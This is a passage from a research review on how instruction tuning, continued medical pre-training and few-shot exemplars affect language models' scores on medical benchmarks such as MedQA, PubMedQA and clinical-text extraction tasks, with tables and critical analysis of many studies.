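| MedNLI | 3.4 | 26.6 | −0.9 | 41.9 |
| Average | 2.1 | 23.0 | 16.3 | 16.7 |

Medical instructions raised the average far more than medical text did for the 13B model, and by about the same amount for the 70B model. These averages are only a rough guide because they mix different measures. The finished 13B model's i2b2 score of 26.3 is also uncertain, because Xie and colleagues report it as 16.6 elsewhere.

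These gains are hard to interpret, mainly because the starting scores were so low. On the five-option MedQA questions, the base models scored 0.0% and 0.5%, far below the 20% expected from guessing, so they must have given almost no usable answers. With one exemplar, the same 13B base model averaged 47.1% in Subramanian and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. Most of the 42.7-point gain from instructions at 13B therefore probably came from the model learning to give an answer at all. The same may be true of the 27.6 points that the 70B model gained from medical text. It is unclear why medical text made the larger model's answers usable but not the smaller one's.

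### The value of the text once the format is familiar

A separate test by Xie and colleagues largely removes this problem. They took the models with and without the added medical text, neither of which had yet had general instruction tuning, and trained each on a dataset's own training questions, which gave both plenty of practice with the format.

| Test (accuracy) | LLaMA 2, 13B | With medical text, 13B | LLaMA 2, 70B | With medical text, 70B |
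|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 80.0 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| MedQA | 46.7 | 49.3 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| MedMCQA | 52.7 | 55.7 | 62.6 | 64.3 |

The medical text now raised scores by an average of 1.9 points at either size. Going from 13B to 70B without it raised scores by 13.1 points on MedQA and 9.9 on MedMCQA. Some knowledge does seem to have been missing, but more parameters supplied much more of it than 129 billion extra tokens did.

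Xie and colleagues conclude that combining medical text with instruction tuning is essential. Their experiment can't establish this, because they did not tune LLaMA 2 on the same instructions without the added medical text. The closest substitute for that missing comparison at 70B is Meta's chat version of LLaMA 2, which had general tuning and no added medical text. It scored 37.6% on MedQA, compared with 0.5% for the base model and 52.3% for the finished Me-LLaMA. General tuning alone produced about 70% of the total gain.

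The closest available comparison for Me-LLaMA at 13B is AlpaCare, a LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 medical instructions. AlpaCare scored 30.4% on MedQA, 12.3 points below Me-LLaMA. But Me-LLaMA's tuning data included a 52,000-sample set from the AlpaCare project and about 160,000 other samples, so the difference in tuning data, rather than the extra medical text, may explain the gap.

Training the 70B model on the instructions took far less compute than training it on the medical text. One pass over the medical text took about 700 hours on 160 processors, or 112,000 processor-hours, while three passes over the instructions took about 1,700 processor-hours.

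### BioInstruct: 25,005 machine-written instructions

If the main shortage is practice, a modest number of instructions should produce most of the gain. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *BioInstruct* with instructions that GPT-4 wrote. They wrote 80 example tasks by hand, then repeatedly showed GPT-4 three of them and asked for new ones. After discarding near-duplicates, they had 25,005 instructions with inputs and answers, which they used to tune the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2, with no added medical text.

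These are the zero-shot gains in accuracy, in points. BioASQ is another set of questions about biomedical research.

| Test | LLaMA 1, 7B | LLaMA 1, 13B | LLaMA 2, 7B | LLaMA 2, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| MedMCQA | 6.4 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| PubMedQA | 16.8 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| BioASQ | 11.0 | 14.4 | 18.9 | 14.2 |
| MedNLI | 9.7 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 5.8 |

As with PaLM, tuning usually helped the smaller model more, with a larger gain at 7B in eight of the ten comparisons. The tuned 7B model beat the untuned 13B model in six of ten, so tuning and a near-doubling of size had roughly similar effects. Tran and colleagues report very narrow confidence intervals, which probably leave out the uncertainty from the limited number of questions. If they used all 1,273 MedQA test questions, the 2.9-point gain is only 1.5 standard errors.

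The other tasks used one exemplar. When extracting information from clinical text, the 7B models gained 2 to 4 F1 points on identifying medications and about 11 on identifying phrases that refer to the same thing. Tran and colleagues report the extraction gain as 5.7%, but the relative gain calculated from their F1 scores is about 12%.

The largest gains were in writing. GPT-4 rated the models' clinical notes and replies to patients for coherence, completeness and naturalness, and LLaMA 2 7B's average rating rose from 2.4 to 4.6. These ratings may have been biased towards GPT-4's own style, because GPT-4 had also written the tuning data. However, the overlap in medical terms with a reference text, which did not depend on GPT-4's ratings, also rose, from 18.9 to 27.9 for notes and from 15.4 to 22.6 for replies. The improvement was therefore not only in style, though the overlap was still low.

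Most of the benefit came from the first 5,000 instructions. Writing continued to improve with more, and extraction dipped at 10,000 before recovering at 25,000. Only MedQA and MedMCQA, the tests that depend most on stored knowledge, did not benefit from the additional data.

Tran and colleagues also tuned LLaMA 2 7B on one type of instruction at a time. Tuning on all the instructions raised its average on the four question-answering tests from 45.7% to 55.5%. The average reached 53.5% with question-answering instructions alone, 52.8% with extraction alone and 52.3% with writing alone. Writing instructions therefore produced two-thirds of the gain, although none were classed as question answering. This is good evidence that the model mostly learnt to follow a prompt. However, the study didn't test tuning on 25,000 non-medical instructions, so it can't show how much the medical content mattered.

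### Ten medical models against their parents

Developers of medical models often report much larger benefits from medical training. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, checked such claims by comparing ten medical language models, of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, with the general models they were built from. They call these general models "base models", but five of the ten comparisons used one that was already instruction-tuned, such as Llama-3-70B-Instruct. We therefore call the starting model the "parent", whether or not it was instruction-tuned.

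They controlled for two things, one of which was the prompt. For each model and dataset, they tried all 110 combinations of 11 prompt formats and 10 sets of three examples on separate validation questions, and kept the one that scored best. In zero-shot tests, they chose only the format. Choosing the best prompt for the medical model and using it for both models would put the parent model at a disadvantage if that prompt suited it badly.

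Small changes in prompt format affected the results. On questions about clinical knowledge, the best format for the medical model Clinical-Camel-70B began with the word "Question" marked with asterisks and an equals sign, while its parent model did best with hash marks and a colon. Clinical-Camel significantly beat its parent on 54.5% of the knowledge datasets and lost on none when both models used prompts chosen for Clinical-Camel. With prompts chosen separately for each model, it lost on 36.4% and won on none.

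Jeong and colleagues also controlled for chance. They resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a win only if the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy lay above zero. Without this rule, one extra correct answer on the 100 medical genetics questions would count as a win, and two equally good models would each win about half the time. The rule should reduce that to about 2.5% each.

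Dropping both controls raised the medical models' zero-shot win rate from 9.0% to 74.2% on knowledge tests, and from 28.0% to 60.0% on questions about clinical notes. With both controls, the results in per cent were:

| Test and setting | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, zero-shot | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge, 3-shot | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Clinical notes, zero-shot | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
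| Clinical notes, 3-shot | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Medical knowledge, after training on each test | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0.0 |
| Clinical notes, after training on each test | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

A tie doesn't prove that two models are equal, because nine of the 13 knowledge datasets are MMLU topics with 100 to 310 questions each, too few to detect a gain of two points. The many losses are harder to dismiss, but a lot of them came from the format of the answers. When Jeong and colleagues restricted answers to the option letters and took the most likely one, the 3-shot loss rate on knowledge tests fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, close to the win rate of 11.2%.

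The results after training on each test agree with those from Me-LLaMA. The medical models never did worse than the general models on knowledge questions, but their average advantage was only 1.6 points. Jeong and colleagues suggest that general models may have little to gain because their pre-training text often includes the same medical articles.

### Text or instructions from the same parent

The ten models differ in what their developers added. Three of them were built from the untuned Llama-2-70B, so they allow a rough comparison between adding medical text and adding medical instructions at the same model size. These are the win, tie and loss rates on clinical notes, in per cent.

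| Model | Main additions | Zero-shot | 3-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-70B | medical articles and guidelines | 0 / 25 / 75 | 33 / 33 / 33 |
| Clinical-Camel-70B | conversations, articles, exam questions | 87.5 / 12.5 / 0 | 0 / 33 / 67 |
| Med42-v1-70B | exam questions, conversations, flash cards | 75 / 25 / 0 | 67 / 33 / 0 |

Without exemplars, the two models whose further training included conversations and questions beat the parent model on most datasets, while the one further trained only on medical text did worse than the parent on most. Jeong and colleagues caution that these wins may be exaggerated, because an untuned parent model may not answer properly without exemplars.

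Clinical-Camel's results support that explanation. The 3-shot test used only three of the eight datasets, because the notes in the others were too long. Without examples, Clinical-Camel beat its parent on seven of the eight datasets, and therefore on at least two of those three. With three examples, it won on none and lost on two. The examples apparently made up for the parent's lack of tuning. Med42-v1 kept its lead, so examples do not always replace tuning, though three datasets are very few to judge from.

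Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, used Meditron-7B, the smaller version, to separate medical knowledge from the ability to follow instructions. Hariprasad gave it and four tuned general models 200 questions from each of three tests. Each question was asked in five wordings without exemplars, and each model's most frequent answer was taken as its final answer. An answer was invalid if its first ten tokens contained no option letter or, for PubMedQA, no "yes", "no" or "maybe".

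| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | Invalid answers, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (medical text, untuned) | 30.0 | 33.5 | 2.0 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B (tuned) | 49.0 | 55.5 | 65.0 | 2.8 |
| Phi-3 Mini, 3.8B (tuned) | 48.0 | 53.0 | 48.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B (tuned) | 45.0 | 45.5 | 42.5 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 2, 2B (tuned) | 40.0 | 43.5 | 33.0 | 1.3 |

Hariprasad concludes that medical knowledge isn't enough without instruction tuning. The PubMedQA failure fits this conclusion, but the comparison is seriously confounded because tuning is only one of many differences between the models. Meditron comes from Llama 2, while the tuned models come from four other families with different pre-training. A fair test would compare Meditron with a tuned version of itself, or with Llama 2 before and after tuning.

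Meditron's score on MedQA also depended on the prompt. It was 4.0% with the original wording and 26.5% to 30.5% with the other four, so the original wording probably caused most of the model's invalid answers on that test. The ten-token limit would also penalise a model that began with an explanation.

Jeong and colleagues avoid the confound by comparing Meditron-7B with the model it was built from. With three exemplars and a prompt chosen for each model, Meditron lost on 76.9% of the knowledge datasets and won on none. Training this small model on medical text did not improve its few-shot performance and seems to have reduced it.

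### Practised tasks and unseen tasks

Gains from instruction tuning are most impressive when the test resembles the tuning data. The clearest case is MedS-Ins, a collection of about 5 million examples covering 122 medical tasks, from *Towards Evaluating and Building Versatile Large Language Models for Medicine* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024; journal version January 2025). Wu and colleagues used it to tune an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had already been trained on extra medical text. Some of the tuned model's results are shown below beside those of the ordinary Llama 3 8B, with three exemplars on every test except MedQA, which had none.

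| Task | Llama 3 | After medical text and MedS-Ins | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (accuracy) | 60.9 | 63.6 | 85.8 |
| Finding chemicals, diseases and species (F1) | 23.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| Diagnosis from a fixed list (accuracy) | 33.7 | 97.5 | 58.1 |
| Choice of cancer treatment category (accuracy) | 56.1 | 98.5 | 84.7 |
| Return to the emergency department within 72 hours (accuracy) | 9.3 | 52.7 | 58.1 |

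The tuned model scored 39 points higher than GPT-4 on diagnosis but 22 points lower on MedQA. Wu and colleagues kept the test questions out of the tuning data, but the two often came from the same datasets, so the model had been trained to choose from the same list of diseases for patients described in the same way. Some of Llama 3's low scores also reflect formatting errors. It scored 9.3% on a true-or-false question about return visits, and Wu and colleagues say it often did not follow the exemplars' format.

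They also acknowledge that they had not yet seen the model generalise to unseen clinical tasks, and suggest that 122 tasks may be too few. Their results are good evidence for tuning a small model on a task for which a hospital has many examples, but little evidence that medical tuning prepares a model for a new task with only a few examples. The same distinction matters for other medical models tuned on a range of language tasks, such as the Llama2-MedTuned models in *Exploring the effectiveness of instruction tuning in biomedical language processing*.

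In *Instruction Tuning and CoT Prompting for Contextual Medical QA with LLMs*, Le, Gong and colleagues (2025) tuned models on PubMedQA's own training questions. Accuracy on the test questions changed as follows.

| Model | Direct answer, before | Direct answer, after | Reasoning first, before | Reasoning first, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6 | 71.4 | 62.0 | 72.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 78.0 |
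| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 71.0 | 67.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.8 | 68.8 | 72.8 | 67.4 |

Le and colleagues write that every model improved, but two of the eight scores fell. With 500 questions, the 6.8-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B is 2.3 standard errors, while the other three direct-answer gains could easily be due to chance. The tuned 8B model scored 5.0 points lower than the 70B model did before PubMedQA training.

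The "before" scores may not come from base models. Le and colleagues call their starting points "pre-trained" and do not say whether they used the instruction-tuned releases. For the largest model they almost certainly did, since Meta appears to have released Llama 3.3 only in tuned form, and *MediQAl*, a French medical benchmark, lists it as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The rise from 64.6% to 71.4% therefore measures the gain from training on PubMedQA, possibly on top of general instruction tuning, and not the difference between an untuned and a tuned model or transfer to a new test.

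Some of Me-LLaMA's gains have the same limitation. Its tuning data included the task of writing the "impression", or conclusion, of a radiology report from the findings, which is also the task in the MIMIC-CXR test. The 70B model's 28.1-point gain there from instruction tuning was therefore on a task it had trained on. The continued pre-training text also included MIMIC-CXR reports, possibly some of those used in the test.

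MedNLI is a better test of transfer because Me-LLaMA's listed medical tuning tasks do not include judging whether one statement follows from another. Instruction tuning raised the 70B model's score on it from 25.6 to 67.5, well above what guessing among three labels would give. Much of this gain may have come from general instruction-following, since Meta's chat version of LLaMA 2 70B scored 51.5 without added medical training. On BioNLI, which poses the same kind of problem with biomedical text, instruction tuning lowered the 70B model's score from 49.9 to 43.6. BioInstruct contained few examples of this type of task, and three of the four models tuned on it scored between 34.6% and 41.7% on MedNLI, not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

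## Experiments on what tuning changes: format, knowledge and use of examples

Untuned LLaMA 2 scored close to zero on MedQA because it gave almost no usable answers, so tuning must teach a model something about how to answer. It could also teach the model new facts or make it better at learning from the exemplars in a prompt. If tuning mostly teaches the answer format and the type of task, a base model should nearly catch up once it gets good exemplars or some practice. If tuning adds knowledge, no prompt should close the gap. If tuning improves learning from exemplars, the same exemplars should help the tuned version more.

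Experiments on exam questions mostly suggest that tuning helps by giving models practice with the format and the task. Models learn new facts slowly during tuning, and learning them can lead to more false answers. Tuning can help a model learn from examples in the prompt, but it often makes the model worse at following examples that contradict what it has already learned.

### How much of an answer tuning changes

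Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and tuned models token by token. They had the tuned model answer 1,000 instructions, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". The base model would also have chosen most of the words that carried the facts of an answer, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dogs.

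Lin and colleagues conclude that a tuned model's knowledge comes mainly from pre-training. Their measure probably understates how much the base and tuned models differ in use, because the base model always continues text that the tuned model has written. Also, 7.8% of a 200-token answer is about 16 tokens, and a single one, such as an opening "Yes" or "No", can determine the rest of the answer. The two models differed most near the start of an answer, where such a word would come.

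### Three exemplars in place of tuning

If the difference is mostly style, a prompt might replace tuning. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens that contains general rules for an assistant and three questions with carefully written answers. The answers are friendly, often use numbered lists and end with a short summary. GPT-4 rated most of the models' responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT rated their safety. These are the average ratings:

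| Model | Base, no exemplars | Base, URIAL | Tuned, no exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

As with news summaries, adding examples to the prompt reversed the ranking of the smaller tuned model and the larger base model. The tuned 7B Llama model beat the 70B base model by 1.14 points without examples, but the 70B base model led by 0.27 points with URIAL.

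Ordinary examples with plain answers raised the 7B base model's rating only to 3.18, so most of URIAL's gain came from its style and rules. GPT-4's ratings may simply favor that style, although its choices between pairs of answers matched people's 87.8% of the time.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* that a gap remains, especially for stronger models. They used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10.

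| Model | First answer, base with URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, base with URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Part of the gap on follow-up questions comes from the prompt, since URIAL's exemplars contain none. When Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up question to each exemplar, the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

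The first answers are a fairer test, and their results differ between the two generations of Llama. In Llama 2, the 70B base model with URIAL beat the tuned 7B model by 0.47 points. In Llama 3, the tuned 8B model beat the 70B base model by 0.58. The large base model's score hardly changed between generations, while the large tuned model's rose from 7.37 to 8.96. Meta's later tuning therefore seems to have added something that three exemplars could not provide, at least for open-ended conversation.

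Zhao and colleagues also found that some of the improvement attributed to exemplars came from the sampling settings. Lin and colleagues had set their models to always choose the most likely token, with a penalty for repetition. With those settings and no exemplars, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 for first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

The most useful experiment for someone with only a few examples compared putting them in the prompt with tuning on them. On first answers, Mistral 7B did about equally well with either method for up to 50 examples. Llama 3.1 8B did better with prompting for 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompt. On follow-ups, both models did better with tuning. Adding examples to the prompt stopped helping after 10 to 30.

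### Giving every model the same practice

Exam questions need less style than conversation does, but a model still has to know how to choose among lettered options. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much of the difference between models comes from practice at this. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and the GSM8K maths problems, with five exemplars each. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

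$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computation used in pre-training, *r* is the score from guessing and ε is random error. Scores start to rise above guessing when computation reaches *c*<sub>e</sub>, and α is how fast they rise after that. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same computation.

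That advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Next, they trained every model on the same practice material, which for MMLU was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. The advantage fell to 0.5 points on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. Older models gained far more from the practice, presumably because developers of newer models had already included similar material in pre-training.

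Two further experiments make this explanation convincing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave only some of the older models the practice, and these outscored the other older models by 8.6 and 22.3 points, much like the gaps between newer and older models. They also tested models with cloze questions, which don't list the options. The model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this form, the newer models' advantage on MMLU was only 0.8 points. On ARC, a school science test, their advantage was 0.1 points in cloze form and 12.0 points with lettered options. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not seem to know more.

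Scale still affected scores after practice, and pre-training computation explained 95% of the variation in MMLU scores among older models, up from 63%. Practice also let smaller models score above chance. The pre-training computation needed to do so fell from about 10²² operations to about 6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000 practice examples. This supports the suspicion that the smallest PaLM base model had more medical knowledge than its near-chance MedQA score suggested.

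The results also give more reason to think that comparisons of recent base and tuned models understate the effect of tuning, because the base models may already have had this practice.

### Facts learned during tuning

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) examines whether tuning can also supply missing knowledge. The researchers first had to establish what their model, a base version of PaLM 2, already knew. They used short factual questions, such as who founded an organisation. They asked each question with ten different sets of four exemplars and sampled 17 answers per set. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct.

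They then tuned the model on sets of questions with different proportions of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, but with 50 passes over the data it eventually learned them all. By then it had become worse at answering other questions. A simple equation fits its accuracy on the test questions, in per cent:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

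*N*<sub>known</sub> and *N*<sub>unknown</sub> are the numbers of known and unknown training facts that the model has learned to answer, and |*D*| is the total number of training facts. If half the facts are unknown and the model learns all of them, the last term subtracts 4.2 points. In the experiment with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training.

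The damage was greatest when all the training facts were unknown. Overall accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8% as training continued. On facts that the base model had always answered correctly when choosing its most likely tokens, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The harm also spread to unrelated types of questions. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give answers with no basis in what it knew. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, a follow-up from 2025, describes other researchers' related finding that after a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to produce the names in that fact in irrelevant contexts.

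Tuning can therefore add facts, but it also does harm. Stopping early avoided most of the harm because the model had not yet learned many of the unknown facts. Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" also helped. With half the facts unknown, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right.

The same study contains evidence that tuning does more than teach a format. The base model got certain facts right with some exemplars and wrong with others. Tuning on these half-known facts raised accuracy on other half-known facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after tuning on well-known facts. Both sets taught the same format, so the choice of facts affected how well the model could use knowledge it already had.

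The experiment tested only one model, with short answers and far more passes over the data than most instruction tuning uses, so the size of the harm may be different in medical tuning. But the general pattern would help explain why adding more machine-written instructions did not improve BioInstruct's scores on the two knowledge exams.

### Exemplars with the wrong labels

A model can use exemplars just to see which labels are allowed, or it can learn from them what the labels mean. These are hard to tell apart when the labels have their ordinary meanings. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, separated them by swapping the labels. Here is how their test would look with a medical label:

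```
Label each tumour as benign or malignant.

Tumour: invasive ductal carcinoma
Label: benign

Tumour: lipoma
Label: malignant

Tumour: squamous cell carcinoma
Label: benign

Tumour: fibroadenoma
Label: malignant

Tumour: melanoma
Label:
```

All four exemplars are labelled wrongly, because carcinomas are malignant and the other two tumours are benign. A model that relies on its pre-training will answer "malignant", while one that follows the exemplars will answer "benign". The scoring uses the true labels, so following the exemplars lowers the score. A model that normally labels 90 of 100 tumours correctly will still score 90% if it ignores the exemplars, about 50% if they confuse it, and 10% if it follows them and swaps every answer.

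Jerry Wei and colleagues tested PaLM and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, on six tasks with two labels each, such as classifying film reviews, and gave 16 exemplars per label. When they swapped every label in the exemplars, PaLM's accuracy against the correct labels fell as low as 31%, so it often followed the exemplars. Flan-PaLM never scored clearly below 50% at any size. Instruction tuning had made the model less likely to follow labels that contradicted the words' usual meanings.

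However, tuning helped when the labels were meaningless words such as "Foo" and "Bar". Flan-PaLM 8B outscored PaLM 8B by 9.6% and nearly matched PaLM 62B. Tuning therefore improved learning from exemplars that did not conflict with prior knowledge, probably partly because Flan-PaLM's tuning data included few-shot prompts.

Tuning does not always cause this loss. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which Jerry Wei and colleagues class as a tuned model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when they swapped all the labels, so it followed the exemplars well. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found that swapped labels affected larger Llama 2 models more, both with and without tuning, though the effect was similar or stronger without it. Tuning on the right data can also restore the ability to follow swapped labels. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning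 in language models* (2023), models tuned on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels became much better at following swapped labels, although they had never trained on them.

In medicine, ignoring a wrong label is usually desirable. But specialist labels can differ from their everyday meanings. PubMedQA, for example, uses "no" for a result that was not statistically significant. A model that keeps applying the everyday meaning will get the question wrong however many exemplars the prompt contains.

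### Steering a model by examples

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, used no false labels but found a similar pattern in newer models. They distinguish examples that bring out an ability the model already has from examples that give it new information, such as how one person answers survey questions. They call the ability to adjust to the second kind in-context steerability.

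One study compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. To avoid understating the tuned versions' performance, it tried three prompt templates on them and kept the best result.

| Type of task | Comparisons | Tuned significantly better | No significant difference | Tuned significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by new information | 76 | 7 | 33 | 35 |
| General abilities | 24 | 8 | 13 | 2 |

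The counts are as Sorensen and colleagues report them, and each row adds up to one less than its total. Even so, tuning clearly harmed steering more than it harmed general abilities.

The losses in accuracy were often small. Gemma's accuracy in predicting individual people's answers to the World Values Survey fell from 42.1% to 40.4% after tuning. But its probabilities got much worse, because it became far too confident in its wrong predictions. Its average loss (−log *p* for the answer the person actually gave) rose from 1.50 to 4.10, so the typical probability it gave to the right answer fell from 22% (e<sup>−1.50</sup>) to 1.7% (e<sup>−4.10</sup>).

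Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may give models strong expectations that examples can't easily override, or that developers train too much on tasks with a single right answer. They did not test these causes separately. But when they tuned base models on tasks where answers vary from person to person, with many examples in each prompt, the tuned models usually matched the base models on new steering tasks and sometimes beat them. As with symbol tuning, the choice of training data mattered more than whether the model was tuned.

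Medical exams mostly test abilities a model already has, so these results give little reason to expect tuning to lower scores on them. Copying how one hospital codes its notes is closer to steering, and a good exam score would not show that a model can do it.

### Reasoning models and worked examples

Since late 2024, many developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer. Few-shot examples can fail to help these models, or can make their answers worse, even when every label is correct.

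The main medical evidence comes from *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), which tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. With no examples in the prompt, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 90.2% with Medprompt, a method that finds similar questions to use as examples, adds written reasoning and takes a vote among several answers. Five examples had helped the tuned GPT-4 in 2023, but they significantly lowered o1-preview's MedQA score over three repeated runs. Across the other medical tests, their effect on o1-preview varied but was negative on average.

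Nori and colleagues suggest that several similar examples may have confused the model. A model that scores 96.0% also has little room to improve, since it misses only about 51 of the 1,273 questions and some of those have faulty answers. That could explain why the examples didn't help, but not why they lowered the score. Taking a vote among several answers still raised o1-preview's scores on every test, so it had some room to improve.

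Outside medicine, the harm can be larger. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gave reasoning models worked solutions to problems chosen for their relevance to the question. One worked solution lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, a maths competition, by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. Three lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, by 4 to 8%. According to *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), worked examples mainly show strong models how to set out an answer and do not improve their reasoning.

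Results from 2026 on whether exemplars help are mixed. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning with altered versions of real-world situations, DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 100% without exemplars and between 88% and 98% with them. Most of the other models also did worse with exemplars, including some that were not built for reasoning. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) compared 12 models on news and legal text. Exemplars raised accuracy by an average of 23.9 points on news but only 3.4 on legal text, and Llama 3.3 70B got worse on both. The small legal gain suggests that exemplars may help less in specialist fields than elsewhere.

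Exemplars still help when they contain information the model needs. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 generally benefited from them on unfamiliar algebra, with little further gain after about ten. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to work out how fruit words were arranged on a hidden graph, which they could not have learned in pre-training. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-6.1-Terra, a current OpenAI model, exceeded 80% accuracy after 32 exemplars.

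### Few-shot accuracy as a measure of usefulness

A few-shot score reflects a model's knowledge, its ability to answer in the required form and how well it learns from exemplars. Exemplars were a reasonable way to show older base models the required form. A reasoning model can usually follow it without them, so the same exemplars may only lower its score. Giving five exemplars to both the base and tuned versions may therefore underestimate the benefit of tuning, while giving none to either may overestimate it, because the base model may lose marks for answering in the wrong form. It is better to choose the best prompt for each version using separate questions, as Jeong and colleagues did for medical models, and to report the scores without exemplars as well.

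The gain from exemplars is also a poor measure of a model's usefulness on its own, because a large gain may just reflect low accuracy without them. GPT-4 gained 2.5 points on MedQA from five exemplars and o1-preview lost accuracy, but o1-preview still answered far more of the questions correctly.

Scoring errors can distort the gain further. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) found that much of the apparent drop in Llama 3.3 70B's score with exemplars came from a program that misread the model's answers. At some exemplar counts, this error was larger than the real effect. Once this error was removed, a few exemplars still lowered the score, and adding more partly restored it.

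A test of whether a model can learn a specialist task from a few examples needs answers that the model can't already know. A hospital could use its own codes for types of referral and measure the model's accuracy when the prompt contains correctly labelled examples, the same examples with their codes shuffled, or only a written description of the codes. If the model did no better with the correct examples than with the description, it would have learned nothing from them beyond what the description provides.

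## Benchmarks on clinical notes and biomedical text

Hospitals and researchers may want a model to find every disease and drug named in a note (named entity recognition), work out which drug affects which protein (relation extraction), sort notes into categories, or check whether a patient meets the criteria for a trial. They seldom need it to answer multiple-choice questions. These four tasks need less stored knowledge than an exam because the evidence is in the text, but they depend more on conventions, such as whether "severe" is part of the disease name in "severe asthma".

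The main alternative to few-shot prompting is fine-tuning, which here means training a model on labelled examples of a single task. Instruction-tuned language models given a few exemplars usually beat small fine-tuned models at answering questions, but lose to them at extracting names and relations. Hardly any of these studies include base models, so they are better evidence of when instruction-tuned models are useful than of how much instruction tuning contributes.

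### Four tuned models against PubMedBERT

Labrak, Rouvier and Dufour (2023), in *A Zero-shot and Few-shot Study of Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models*, tested ChatGPT, Flan-UL2 (20 billion parameters), Tk-Instruct (3 billion) and Alpaca (7 billion), all now long out of date. They compared these instruction-tuned models with PubMedBERT, a 110-million-parameter model pre-trained on biomedical articles and fine-tuned for each task. The table gives the highest score among the four instruction-tuned models.

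| Task | Best zero-shot | Best 5-shot | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classification** | | | |
| HoC, cancer topics | 62.2 | 54.9 | 82.8 |
| LitCovid, Covid-19 topics | 67.2 | 72.8 | 90.6 |
| PubHealth, truth of health claims | 72.5 | 66.3 | 75.4 |
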